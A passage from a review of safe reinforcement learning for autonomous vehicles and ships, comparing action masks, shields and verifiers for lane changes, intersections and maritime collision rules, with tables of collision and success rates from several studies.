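Fulton and Platzer tested the new method in a cruise-control task where the strength of the car's response changed from one episode to the next. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204, and it collected more reward. In a further test, a car had to drive through a junction with another vehicle and then past a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing.

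This is an improvement, but the correct model has to be on the list, so someone must have anticipated the icy road. The proof also doesn't strictly cover the code the researchers ran, because they translated the monitors into Python by hand and divided continuous quantities into steps. They point to a verified compiler that would close this small gap.

Both methods choose from a short list of commands, whereas a production car can accelerate by any amount within its limits. Keck, Zöllner and colleagues (2021) address the continuous case in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control* by restricting the network's output to a safe set that depends on the current state, mainly to prevent rear-end collisions.

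Under the inequality above, the follower may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the gap is 9.5 metres, but only at about 1.2 m/s² when the gap is 8 metres and everything else is the same. If the network outputs 2 m/s² at the shorter gap, projection reduces it to about 1.2. Every other output above the limit is reduced to the same value. A mask for continuous actions can instead rescale the network's whole output range so that its ends match the limits of the safe set. This keeps different outputs distinct, but the acceleration a given output produces then depends on the state.

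### Lane changes and the safe distance

When changing lanes, an agent must also account for the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the first verified agents for this task. The agent uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of the table used in Q-learning. The network receives only 13 numbers about the traffic. The agent drives on simulated motorways with any number of lanes and aims to stay as close as possible to a desired speed by making sensible lane changes.

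The verifier is based on the safe distance. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method as a baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. They describe it as testing the actions in order of estimated value and carrying out the first one that passes. This selects the same action as a mask would.

The agent learned the task without causing a collision and did better than a complex rule-based program. This counters the common worry that an agent confined to safe actions will drive worse than a hand-written program. However, the traffic was simulated, and the later rebuild shows how much the results depend on the way the other vehicles drive.

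### Lane changes in recorded traffic

In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, replaced the simulated traffic with recordings from highD, a collection of vehicle movements on German motorways. In each task, the agent took the place of one vehicle in a recording of about 12 seconds and had to reach the spot where that vehicle ended up. They trained the agent on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

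The agent has four actions: change left, change right, continue in the lane, and stay in the lane under a cruise controller that is safe indefinitely. The last is reserved for emergencies. The agent sees the distances and relative speeds of up to six vehicles within 150 metres, its own speed and acceleration, and the distance to its goal.

For every action that keeps the car on the road, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The action passes if the car stays out of every region that another vehicle could reach, according to set-based prediction, and ends in an invariably safe state. If no action passes, the emergency cruise controller takes over.

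The team first compared three learning algorithms without the mask to choose one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities in small, limited steps, reached the goal in 93.5% of tests, against 89.7% for a deep Q-network, and trained in half the time. The team then trained PPO with and without the mask, using both an LSTM network, which has a memory of earlier moments, and an MLP network, which doesn't.

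| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Without mask, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Without mask, no memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With mask, with memory | 0% | 87.5% |
| With mask, no memory | 0% | 75.4% |

The mask cut the collision rate from about 1% to zero, but it also lowered the share of goals reached by 7.5 to 21.7 percentage points. Krasowski and colleagues call the agents with and without the mask comparable, which overstates the performance of the agent that missed a quarter of its goals.

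Part of this drop in the success rate comes from having the mask switched on. Agents that had trained without a mask and were given one only for the test also reached the goal in 87% of cases and caused no collisions. The predicted regions leave little free road in dense traffic, so any agent has to hang back. Only the agent without memory lost the remaining 12 points, and that loss comes from training with the mask.

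Some of the missed goals may have been unreachable for any law-abiding driver, because each goal is the position where the human driver ended up, and the human drivers in the recordings sometimes violated the safe distance to get there. The masked agents never violated the safe distance, yet their average speeds were almost the same as the human drivers'.

In the opposite swap, agents that had trained with the mask and then drove without it collided in 23% and 27% of the tests, while agents that had never had a mask collided in about 1%. The mask had kept the agents trained with it out of dangerous situations, so they had never learned how to get out of one. Agents trained this way therefore need the mask whenever they drive.

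The mask also slows training. A training step took 5.46 seconds with the mask, about 49 times the 0.112 seconds it took without the mask, because the planner has to generate and check trajectories for all the actions instead of one. The masked agents needed only a third as many steps, one million instead of three million, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

Two features of the test make the zero less impressive. First, the original drivers made only one lane change per ten recordings, so most tests of this lane-changing agent didn't require a lane change. Second, recorded vehicles can't react to the agent and may hit it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues left out scenarios with collisions that the agent didn't cause, which fits the standard of legal safety but means the table doesn't show how often other vehicles hit the agent.

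The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the safe-distance formula. The study assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s² for all vehicles, a braking figure taken from mid-sized cars such as the BMW 320i. On a wet road, where cars can't brake that hard, the required distance would be much too short. The study warns that setting physical limits too low makes the predicted regions too small and the car unsafe.

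### Fixed gaps and constant speeds

Many published checks are simpler and faster than this. In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a deep Q-network to choose between staying in the lane, changing left and changing right. They simulated a three-lane loop almost 7 km long, with up to 12 other cars. A separate rule-based program controlled the speed.

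When the agent picks a lane change, the shield described by Wang and colleagues predicts the paths of vehicles in the target lane by assuming that they keep their lane and present speed. If the distance to any of them falls below a fixed threshold, the car stays in its lane. Two of the ten test runs with the shield ended in a collision, compared with eight of ten for the plain deep Q-network, although the paper describes the shield as ensuring "absolute security". With the shield, average speed was also slightly higher, at 47.0 instead of 46.2 mph, and lane changes fell from 37 per run to 9. Because there were only ten runs, the shield's eight successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%.

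The proof by induction fails for this shield at three points:

- **The prediction covers only one future.** If a car in the target lane brakes at 8 m/s² for two seconds, it ends up 16 metres short of where the shield expects it.
- **A fixed gap ignores speed.** In the earlier example, a car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 needed 43 metres, but if both travel at 20 m/s, 8 metres are enough. A threshold of 20 metres would be dangerous for the faster car and too strict when the speeds are equal.
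- **Nobody has verified the fallback.** The shield assumes that staying in the lane is safe, but the car ahead may be braking as well.

A second example is merging, where two roads join at a known point and cars must negotiate who goes first. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, gave their agent seven actions: five small changes in acceleration, a hard brake, and a release of that brake. The agent learned by an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions while others estimate how good the results will be. It trained first among robot cars that strictly obeyed the right of way, then among eight copies of itself with different degrees of politeness.

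Three separate masks limit the agent's choice of action. A kinematic mask keeps acceleration and its rate of change within comfortable limits, a traffic-rule mask enforces the speed limit, and a safety mask keeps a distance from the car ahead. Separating them is good engineering because only one mask has to be updated when the speed limit changes. The traffic-rule mask also lets a merging car exceed the limit within 100 metres of the merge point.

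The agent succeeded in all 100 test scenarios. But Hu and colleagues also put the same three masks on four other drivers, and the results show how little of this success was due to the masks:

| Driver, all with the same masks | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full method | 100% |
| Hand-written rules for yielding | 94% |
| Agent after the first training stage only | 93% |
| Standard car-following model | 80% |
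| Agent trained without the two stages | 77% |

Some agents crashed even with masks, so the masks did not guarantee safety. The safety mask considers only the car ahead in the same lane, but the main danger in merging is the car on the other road. The mask's distance comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers normally follow one another, which doesn't calculate the worst the car ahead could do. The agent avoided cars on the other road because collisions lowered its reward. The authors acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee the agent's safety.

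Such checks can still be useful, although they don't justify claiming a guarantee. They take little computation, need no detailed model, and remove plainly foolish actions, which was Hu and colleagues' stated purpose.

### Looking beyond the planning horizon

Some traffic rules are hard to enforce because, as with the car approaching the wall, a violation becomes unavoidable long before it happens. Suppose a car is overtaking a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes into view. German rules require the car to be in the right-hand lane at the sign, but the truck is in the way. A planner with a two-second horizon covers only 50 metres at 25 m/s, and by the time the sign is that close, it may be too late to finish overtaking or drop back.

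Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, try to solve this by learning. A conventional planner proposes two-second trajectories and discards any that the car couldn't drive or that would end in a collision. A critic, a neural network that estimates future reward, then scores the rest. The reward measures how well the car satisfies a rule written in signal temporal logic, so a low score means a violation is likely later.

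They trained the critic on three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, and staying in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. They used 100 highD scenarios and added a no-overtaking sign to each, since the originals contain none.

The critic's scores began to fall about 70 metres before a sign, while a planner without learning reacted at 50 metres. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 metres give the car 0.8 seconds more. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because its input includes signs up to 100 metres away and the other planner's detection range was 50 metres. The scores also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over.

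For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky. Its estimates for the third rule were unstable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complicated interactions between vehicles. They conclude that their method outperforms the planner without learning, but their evidence is maps of these scores and training curves. Without violation rates for the two planners, it is unclear whether the car breaks fewer rules. They also rank the three rules in a rulebook, with the safe distance first, but train on each rule separately, so the experiments don't test what happens when rules conflict.

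The critic penalizes violations of the three rules but doesn't enforce any of them, so a trajectory that breaks a rule can still be chosen if it scores well otherwise. Combining such a critic with a mask could be useful, because the critic could steer the agent away from situations in which the mask would block every action.

### When other drivers misbehave

The 2026 study by Yan and colleagues is the most informative recent test because it compares several methods in the same traffic, then makes that traffic hostile. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator and can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lane. The verifier checks whether the agent is a safe distance from four vehicles, the ones ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next lane. A 16-row table lists the actions the verifier approves for each combination of results.

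The learning part consists of 11 deep Q-networks. The first chooses among all four actions. If the verifier rejects its choice, a second network trained without that action chooses among the other three, and so on. The reward depends on speed, but the agent earns it only while it keeps the required distances.

In the hostile version, vehicles in the next lane may force their way across when the agent comes close. On average, each has a chance of about 5% of doing so. These are the shares of runs without any collision:

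| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, hostile | Merging, hostile | Exiting, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 62.0% | 27.5% |
| Limit on average cost | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% | 48.7% | 64.2% |
| Check by Mirchevska and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
| Method of Yan and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 95.4% | 92.7% |

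Both verified methods were almost perfect in ordinary traffic, where the soft cost limit was unreliable. In hostile traffic on two lanes, the older verified method did no better than the cost limit. On a road with more than two lanes, the newer method had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4% of runs in hostile traffic.

A better verifier may explain much of the gap between the last two rows. When Yan and colleagues gave the older check their own extensions, one of which counts a vehicle straddling the lane line as being in both lanes, its hostile two-lane result rose from 38.0% to 87.5%. But when they kept these extensions and removed the extra networks from their own method, its result fell to 38.8%. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear whether the extensions or the extra networks account for the improvement.

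The table of approved actions also does not prove that those actions are safe. It uses only the distances before the action, so it allows "faster" even when the gap is barely large enough. If the car is too close to all four vehicles, the table still lists keeping speed as safe, apparently because at least one action must be allowed.

A forced cut-in is usually the other driver's fault, so a study based on legal safety could have excluded many of these crashes. Yan and colleagues count every collision, so their 7% can't be compared directly with the zero reported by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff. The 7% is more useful to a passenger, but it comes from tests at low speeds for a motorway, with the agent limited to 10 m/s and the other vehicles starting at 5 to 6 m/s. The agent also received exact positions from the simulator instead of using sensors.

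The two methods differed in task success as well as safety. In the normal exiting test, the car took its exit in 80.2% of runs with the new method and 42.3% with the older check.

*Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2026) combines a learning agent with safety rules written in first-order logic, which can express statements about all vehicles or about at least one vehicle. On highD, the agent avoided unsafe actions in training and testing. It also learned faster and coped better with new motorway scenarios than agents without the rules. "Unsafe" here means forbidden by the rules, so the safety result depends on how well the rules capture real danger.

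### Which rules the checks enforced

The word "safe" covers rather different things in these studies:

| Study | Enforced by a check | Only rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer, both methods | No collision with the car ahead | No further traffic rule |
| Mirchevska and colleagues | Safe distance | Driving close to a desired speed |
| Krasowski and colleagues | No collision through the agent's fault, safe distance, staying on the road | Reaching the goal and its lane |
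| Wang and colleagues | Fixed gap when changing lanes, staying in the permitted lanes | Speed, no needless lane changes |
| Hu and colleagues | Speed limit, gap to the car ahead, limits on acceleration | Right of way, no collisions with the other road, not impeding others |
| Huang and colleagues | No collision within the planned two seconds | Safe distance, no-overtaking sign, not driving faster than traffic on the left |
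| Yan and colleagues | Safe distances to four vehicles | Speed, completing a merge or exit |

The masks and shields almost exclusively enforce the distance to other vehicles, which is only one of the motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised. Only the merging agent has a speed limit in its mask, even though human drivers broke this rule more often than any other except the safe distance. Adding a speed limit would be easy because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a planner can discard every trajectory that exceeds it. Enforcing a no-overtaking sign would be much harder, because the check would have to look further ahead than the two or three seconds these planners cover.

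## What have they achieved at city intersections?

At city intersections, a strict mask has prevented every collision that would have been the agent's fault, but it has also often kept the agent from crossing. On recorded traffic from Aachen, the masked agent reached its goal in only 25 to 30% of tests. Masks that tolerate a small risk have let the car cross much more freely, but only in simulated traffic where the drivers' behavior roughly matches the mask's assumptions.

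### What an intersection adds

On a motorway, nearby vehicles all travel in the same direction, so keeping a safe distance from a few of them avoids most dangers. At an intersection, paths cross, so a safe following distance doesn't protect a car from one coming from the side. Each approaching vehicle may also turn left, turn right or go straight, and a verifier has to consider all three if the vehicle's route is unknown.

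Under priority rules, a driver with right of way enters the junction while another car is still approaching, expecting it to stop. A verifier that doesn't include these rules can't assume the other car will stop, so the agent has to wait.

### Two checks for every action

Krasowski and colleagues built the strict mask in 2022 for an agent with 63 regular actions and one fail-safe action. Its verifier, which normally runs every 0.4 seconds, tests each regular action together with a fail-safe ending, either braking at once or leaving the junction before braking. Each pair must pass two checks.

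The lane check uses braking sets, which contain the invariably safe states where the car is within the speed limit and can avoid a collision by braking alone. The whole trajectory has to stay inside the current lane's set and, during a lane change, the target lane's set too.

The intersection check uses conflict zones, which are stretches of the agent's lane that another vehicle could also drive across on any route open to it. For each vehicle within 50 metres, set-based prediction gives the earliest time it could reach its conflict zone. The verifier treats the zone as occupied from then on and rejects any trajectory that enters it.

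Suppose another car is 40 metres from the conflict zone and travelling at 10 m/s. At constant speed, it would arrive after 4 seconds. If it accelerated at 8 m/s² up to 60 km/h, it would arrive after about 2.6 seconds, so the agent's car must be clear of the zone by then. The verifier applies this deadline even if the other car has to give way. The agent also can't plan to cross behind the other car, because the zone stays blocked until that car has passed.

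The mask keeps only the pairs that pass both checks, so an action must pass both with the same ending. For example, the mask removes an action that passes the lane check only with braking and the intersection check only with accelerating out of the junction. The agent loses 10 points of reward each time the car has to fall back on its stored fail-safe ending, and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

### The test in Aachen

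The test used drone recordings of two four-way intersections in Aachen (Bendplatz and Frankenburg) and a T-junction at Heckstraße. Krasowski and colleagues produced about 5,000 scenarios by removing one vehicle from each recording and giving the agent that vehicle's start and destination. They trained on 70% of the scenarios and tested on the rest. The baseline agent had neither safety check, but the verifier still stopped it from choosing senseless actions.

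These are the shares of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal, with the shares in which it caused a collision in brackets:

| Agent | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Neither (baseline) | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |

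The agent with both checks caused no collisions in training either. But the team had discarded scenarios that began in an unsafe state or in which another vehicle suddenly appeared close to the agent during the first planning cycle, so this result applies to situations that satisfy the verifier's assumptions from the start. As in the team's motorway study, the count also excludes collisions that other drivers caused.

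At Heckstraße, the full mask cut the goal-reaching rate from 75.0% to 28.8%. This was a much larger drop than on the motorway, where even the worse of the two masked agents reached three quarters of its goals. Because the car failed so often without crashing, it presumably spent most of its time waiting.

### The crossing check causes the loss

The two middle rows of the table come from an ablation study, which switches off parts of a system to see what each contributes. The lane check alone raised the goal-reaching rate by about 10 percentage points at Bendplatz and Frankenburg and lowered it by 4 at Heckstraße. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions. The intersection check alone lowered the rate at all three sites, by 14 to 23 points.

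Adding the intersection check to an agent that already had the lane check caused an even larger loss, of 29 to 46 points. Part of the extra loss may come from requiring both checks to approve the same ending, but the study doesn't test that.

Neither check is enough by itself. At Heckstraße, both agents with a single check collided more often than the baseline, but the difference was only about seven collisions against four in fewer than 300 test scenarios.

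The paper attributes the low goal-reaching rate mainly to cautious parameters, which its guarantee requires under the current assumptions. It predicts that adding traffic rules would help at crowded junctions. This is plausible because the human drivers in the recordings relied on those rules to reach the same destinations.

### What "compliant" can mean here

The Aachen study left out traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. It also left out a fourth site, a more complex T-junction at Neuköllner Strasse, because the masked agent mostly stopped there and couldn't reach its goal without taking signs and lights into account. The agent knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle.

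"Compliant" can therefore mean only that the car kept a safe distance, obeyed the speed limit, turned only in permitted directions and stayed out of conflict zones that other motor vehicles could reach. The results don't cover red lights or crosswalks. An agent that waits for everybody will rarely violate another driver's right of way, but it also waits when it has priority, which holds up the traffic behind it.

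A manoeuvre that avoids collisions can still break traffic rules. In a case study from *SanDRA*, a car approached a German junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and a language model proposed manoeuvres for it. The last proposal was provably free of collisions for the 2.5 seconds checked, but no trajectory for it also satisfied three formalised traffic rules, so the car had to use a fail-safe manoeuvre and stop.

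Some city traffic rules are easy to put into a mask because they depend only on the agent's own car and the map. Guo and colleagues' agent, described by Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, uses masks to enforce speed limits and ban illegal turns at intersections without traffic lights. Right of way is harder because it also depends on where other drivers are and what they intend to do. In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues train an agent to take traffic rules into account and add a safety checker based on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for determining when a car is to blame for a dangerous situation.

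### Accepting a small risk

The alternative is to predict what other drivers will probably do, instead of everything they could do. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a mask for left turns at a T-junction without signs. The agent can wait, which is always allowed, or set off at one of three accelerations. The verifier assumes that other cars keep their speed and surrounds each predicted position with a margin that grows over time. It rejects an acceleration if the agent's path would overlap any of these areas before the turn is complete.

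Their bound on the risk comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average. If the margin is k standard deviations wide and the prediction errors are symmetric, the probability that a car gets closer than the margin allows is at most 1/(2k²). For m cars, the bound is m/(2k²).

In Isele and colleagues' example, the margin is 15 metres and the standard deviation is 5 metres, so k is 3 and the bound is 5.6% per car. They then assume that other drivers also try to avoid a crash. They attribute 4 metres of the deviation to the driver's control and 3 metres to noise (4² + 3² = 5²), and let the driver correct by 8 metres in the safe direction. The noise would then have to exceed 23 metres, or 7.7 of its own standard deviations, which lowers the bound to 0.85%. Much of the guarantee therefore depends on other drivers' cooperation, and Isele and colleagues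 acknowledge that it is weaker than those of other methods.

In practice, the agent did much better than this bound. It had no collisions in 20,000 simulated training runs, and it learned to keep further away from other cars when traffic was light. As it learned this, it also ran out of time more often, but a larger penalty for doing so changed that.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, calculate the risks in advance. They divide positions and speeds into a grid. For each state and action, they compute the highest possible probability of completing a left turn without a collision, assuming that the car always takes the safest action afterwards. The mask permits actions for which this probability is above 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one available. The researchers accept some risk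 because a hard constraint may leave the car with no permitted action when uncertainty is high.

They ran 10,000 simulations of each situation. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps needed to complete the turn:

| Agent | One pedestrian | One car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Unmasked | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
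| Masked | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |
| Random choice among approved actions | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |

The last row shows that the mask keeps the agent safe, while learning makes it faster. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the masked agent took 28% longer than the unmasked one but had no collisions. Raising the collision penalty wasn't a good substitute for the mask, because at a penalty of 5 the unmasked agent did not move.

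The 0.9999 threshold applies to each decision separately, so the guarantee over many decisions is weaker. Small risks can add up, as in the four-step example by Könighofer and colleagues. If each of 28 decisions added as much as 0.01% risk, the total could in principle approach 0.3%. The simulations can't confirm the threshold, since a policy that crashes on average once in 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a crash.

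*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to busier junctions. Computing the risks for every combination of road users would take too long, so the program considers one car and one pedestrian at a time, which already requires about 23 million states. In traffic, it evaluates every such pair and uses the lowest probability of success. This estimate is generally optimistic, because avoiding ten cars is harder than avoiding the most dangerous one. The program always assumes that one more car and one more pedestrian may be hidden from view.

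The masked agent had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, despite sensor errors and obstacles that blocked its view. In the busiest scenario, it was almost as fast as the unmasked agent, which took about half as long as the hand-written rules.

The small permitted risk probably matters less than the other drivers' behaviour in explaining why these cars get across and the Aachen agent doesn't. In the first of the two Bouton studies, the other car's acceleration differs from a known rule by at most 1 m/s², while the Aachen verifier allows for 8 m/s² in either direction. The simulated drivers also give way when the agent enters the junction, which recorded drivers can't do. Because the mask and the simulator use nearly the same model of drivers, the tests don't show how often the mask would fail with real drivers.

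### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent checks get more cars across, but without a hard guarantee of safety. Checks are still worth having because agents trained only with rewards and penalties remain dangerous at intersections. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), an agent with a carefully designed reward collided in 19.6% of tests in light traffic and 38.8% in dense traffic, at junctions it hadn't seen in training.

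*Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (Song, 2026) compared a mask with a softer correction at a simulated junction shared by up to 10 cars and 15 delivery robots. The mask, which assumed constant speeds, reduced the collision rate from 18.5% to 7.1% and raised the success rate from 25.4% to 61.5%. A mask can therefore help an agent reach its goal if the agent performs badly enough without one. The mask also caused the longest delays, because vehicles often stopped when slowing down would have been enough.

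The softer method uses a learned model to predict the next second and shifts the chosen action slightly in the safer direction. It did better on both measures, with 4.8% collisions and 81.6% success. This is weak evidence against masks in general, because the softer method could adjust acceleration and steering continuously, while the mask used a list of discrete actions and a crude prediction.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, use a safety filter that tightens its limits when the agent is uncertain. Their system also switches between a safe strategy and a more flexible one. In simulation, this improved safety without slowing traffic.

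Shields that keep the worst-case assumption can intervene unnecessarily. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a car that learns another car's position only after a delay. The shield must prevent a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, so it intervenes earlier and for longer as the delay grows, even when the worst case never happens.

The best recent figures come from *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which the first automated car in each lane chooses "stop" or "go" ten times a second and broadcasts its choice to the other cars. A shield in each car ranks the "go" requests, mainly by waiting time and queue length. It changes a request to "stop" if the request conflicts with a higher-ranked one or with the predicted path of a human-driven car. If the shield rejects every request and the cars have been waiting too long, it checks the requests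 again and may let one car through. The Aachen verifier has no such procedure for ending a standstill.

In simulations with 90 vehicles, half of them automated, 97.5% crossed the intersection and 0.10% collided. Without the exchange of intentions, these figures worsened to 90.8% and 1.22%. A cautious rule-based controller got every vehicle across, but the average crossing took 97 seconds instead of 35.

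The shield has no formal guarantee, and it depends on human drivers behaving predictably. Fan and colleagues tested it in heavy traffic where most human drivers were aggressive and some suddenly braked, accelerated or forced a lane change. All the vehicles got across, but the collision rate was 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in similarly heavy traffic without these manoeuvres.

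## How well do masked agents follow the rules for ships and traffic signals?

In simulation, masked agents have followed the formalised rules for ships and traffic signals without violations, usually with a modest loss of performance. A masked ship obeyed the international collision rules in every test encounter with another vessel and reached its goal in 86.3% of them. An agent with only a reward for keeping clear of other ships reached its goal in 90.7%, but it collided in 2.85%. The ship result covers only encounters between two vessels, because the rules can require contradictory actions when there are three. Traffic signals are easier to mask because the controller sets every light.

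### Right of way at sea

The Aachen verifier ignored right of way, which probably contributed to its agent's long waits. Ships on the open sea have no lanes or signs, so right of way does most of the work of preventing collisions. The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), from 1972, distinguishes three kinds of encounter between two power-driven vessels on a collision course:

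| Encounter | Who gives way | How |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | The vessel that has the other on its right | Turns right |
| Head-on | Both vessels | Turn right |
| Overtaking | The faster vessel | Turns to either side |

A vessel that gives way must turn far enough for the other vessel's crew to notice. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the other vessel, called the "stand-on" vessel, must keep its course and speed.

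Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these rules in temporal logic and built a mask from them. With the vessel names left out and their chosen times filled in, the crossing rule is

G( persistent crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s]( clear right turn ) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s]( ¬collision possible ) ).

In every crossing encounter that lasts, the ship must make a clear right turn within 130 seconds. It must also be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins. The terms have these meanings:

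- **Collision possible:** if both ships keep their course and roughly their speed, they will pass within about two ship lengths of each other, or collide, in the next 420 seconds.
- **Crossing:** a collision is possible, and the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of the bow and heading left.
- **Persistent:** the encounter has just begun and will last at least 60 seconds if neither ship changes course or speed.
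- **Clear right turn:** the course changes by at least 20 degrees to the right.

Suppose a ship is travelling north at 5 m/s and another is approaching from the east at the same speed, each 2,100 metres from the point where their paths cross. They would meet in 420 seconds, so the encounter begins. The other ship is on the northbound ship's right, so the northbound ship must turn right, which takes it behind the other. If it uses the full 200 seconds, it leaves the collision course 220 seconds before the two would have met.

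### Which rule applies now

The same action can be compulsory in one encounter and forbidden in another, so the verifier has to know which rule is in force. Krasowski and Althoff track this with a statechart, a diagram of possible situations and the conditions for moving from one to another. Each situation has its own set of approved actions:

| Situation | Approved actions |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | All regular actions |
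| Stand-on vessel | Keep course and speed |
| Giving way in a crossing or head-on encounter | Right turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Giving way while overtaking | Turns to the better side that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | The emergency manoeuvre |

With two ships, at most one encounter rule can apply at a time. For example, the other ship can't be both on the right, where the agent must give way, and on the left, where the agent must stand on. The emergency rule outranks the others, and giving way outranks standing on. Once the agent starts to give way, it must continue until the collision course is resolved or an emergency begins.

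The regular actions combine seven accelerations with seven turning rates. The paper gives a total of 49 actions including the emergency manoeuvre, although the regular actions alone make 49. The agent has no choice of action when it is the stand-on vessel or in an emergency. It therefore learns only how to reach the goal when no rule applies and which legal manoeuvre to use when it has to give way.

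### Searching for a legal turn

A single turn may not be enough to get out of the other ship's way, so the verifier looks for a complete manoeuvre:

1. It selects the turns that change the course by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds. The two fastest turning rates, about 0.7 and 1.0 degrees per second, produce turns of 28 and 41 degrees.
2. It simulates each turn while the other ship keeps its course and speed. As a margin, it enlarges the other ship's outline by two ship lengths.
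3. It approves the turn if the ships never overlap and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
4. Otherwise, it adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either repeats the turn or sails straight ahead at the same or a higher speed. It continues in this way for up to 200 seconds.

Once a simulated manoeuvre has switched to sailing straight, it keeps the same acceleration. This limits the number of combinations, which makes the search fast enough to run while the ship sails.

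The search covers only one future for the other ship, in which it keeps its course and speed. The lane-changing shield by Wang and colleagues had the same weakness, but here the assumption has a legal basis, because the rules require a stand-on vessel to keep both. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should also turn right, so assuming that it sails straight makes the agent turn further than necessary.

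A separate check covers ships that break the rules. It uses set-based prediction to find where the other ship could be over the next 180 seconds, assuming the ship can accelerate at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. At that limit, the ship could be 81 metres from its expected position after one minute and 729 metres after three. The emergency controller takes over if the agent's ship would enter the predicted region by keeping its course and speed.

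This controller normally steers towards a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, steering that way could increase the danger, so the controller first turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is coming from almost directly behind and speeding up would be enough to get clear, the controller speeds up. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than twice the length of the agent's ship away.

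### The test with two ships

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded ship traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. The agent controls a 175-metre container ship that starts 2 to 3.5 kilometres from where the two ships would come closest. The other ship keeps a nearly constant course and speed and doesn't react.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent, each trained with PPO from ten different random seeds. The plain agent had a penalty for collisions but neither a mask nor a compliance reward. The rule-reward agent also had the compliance reward, a penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and approach speed. The masked agent had this penalty and the mask.

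| Agent in the constructed tests | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s |
| Rule-reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s |
| Masked | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s |

The masked agent had no collisions or violations during training either, while the other two agents collided in about 5% of runs throughout. It reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent, and its trips were 19% longer. That trade-off is worthwhile for a container ship, and the loss is far smaller than the one the full mask caused in Aachen.

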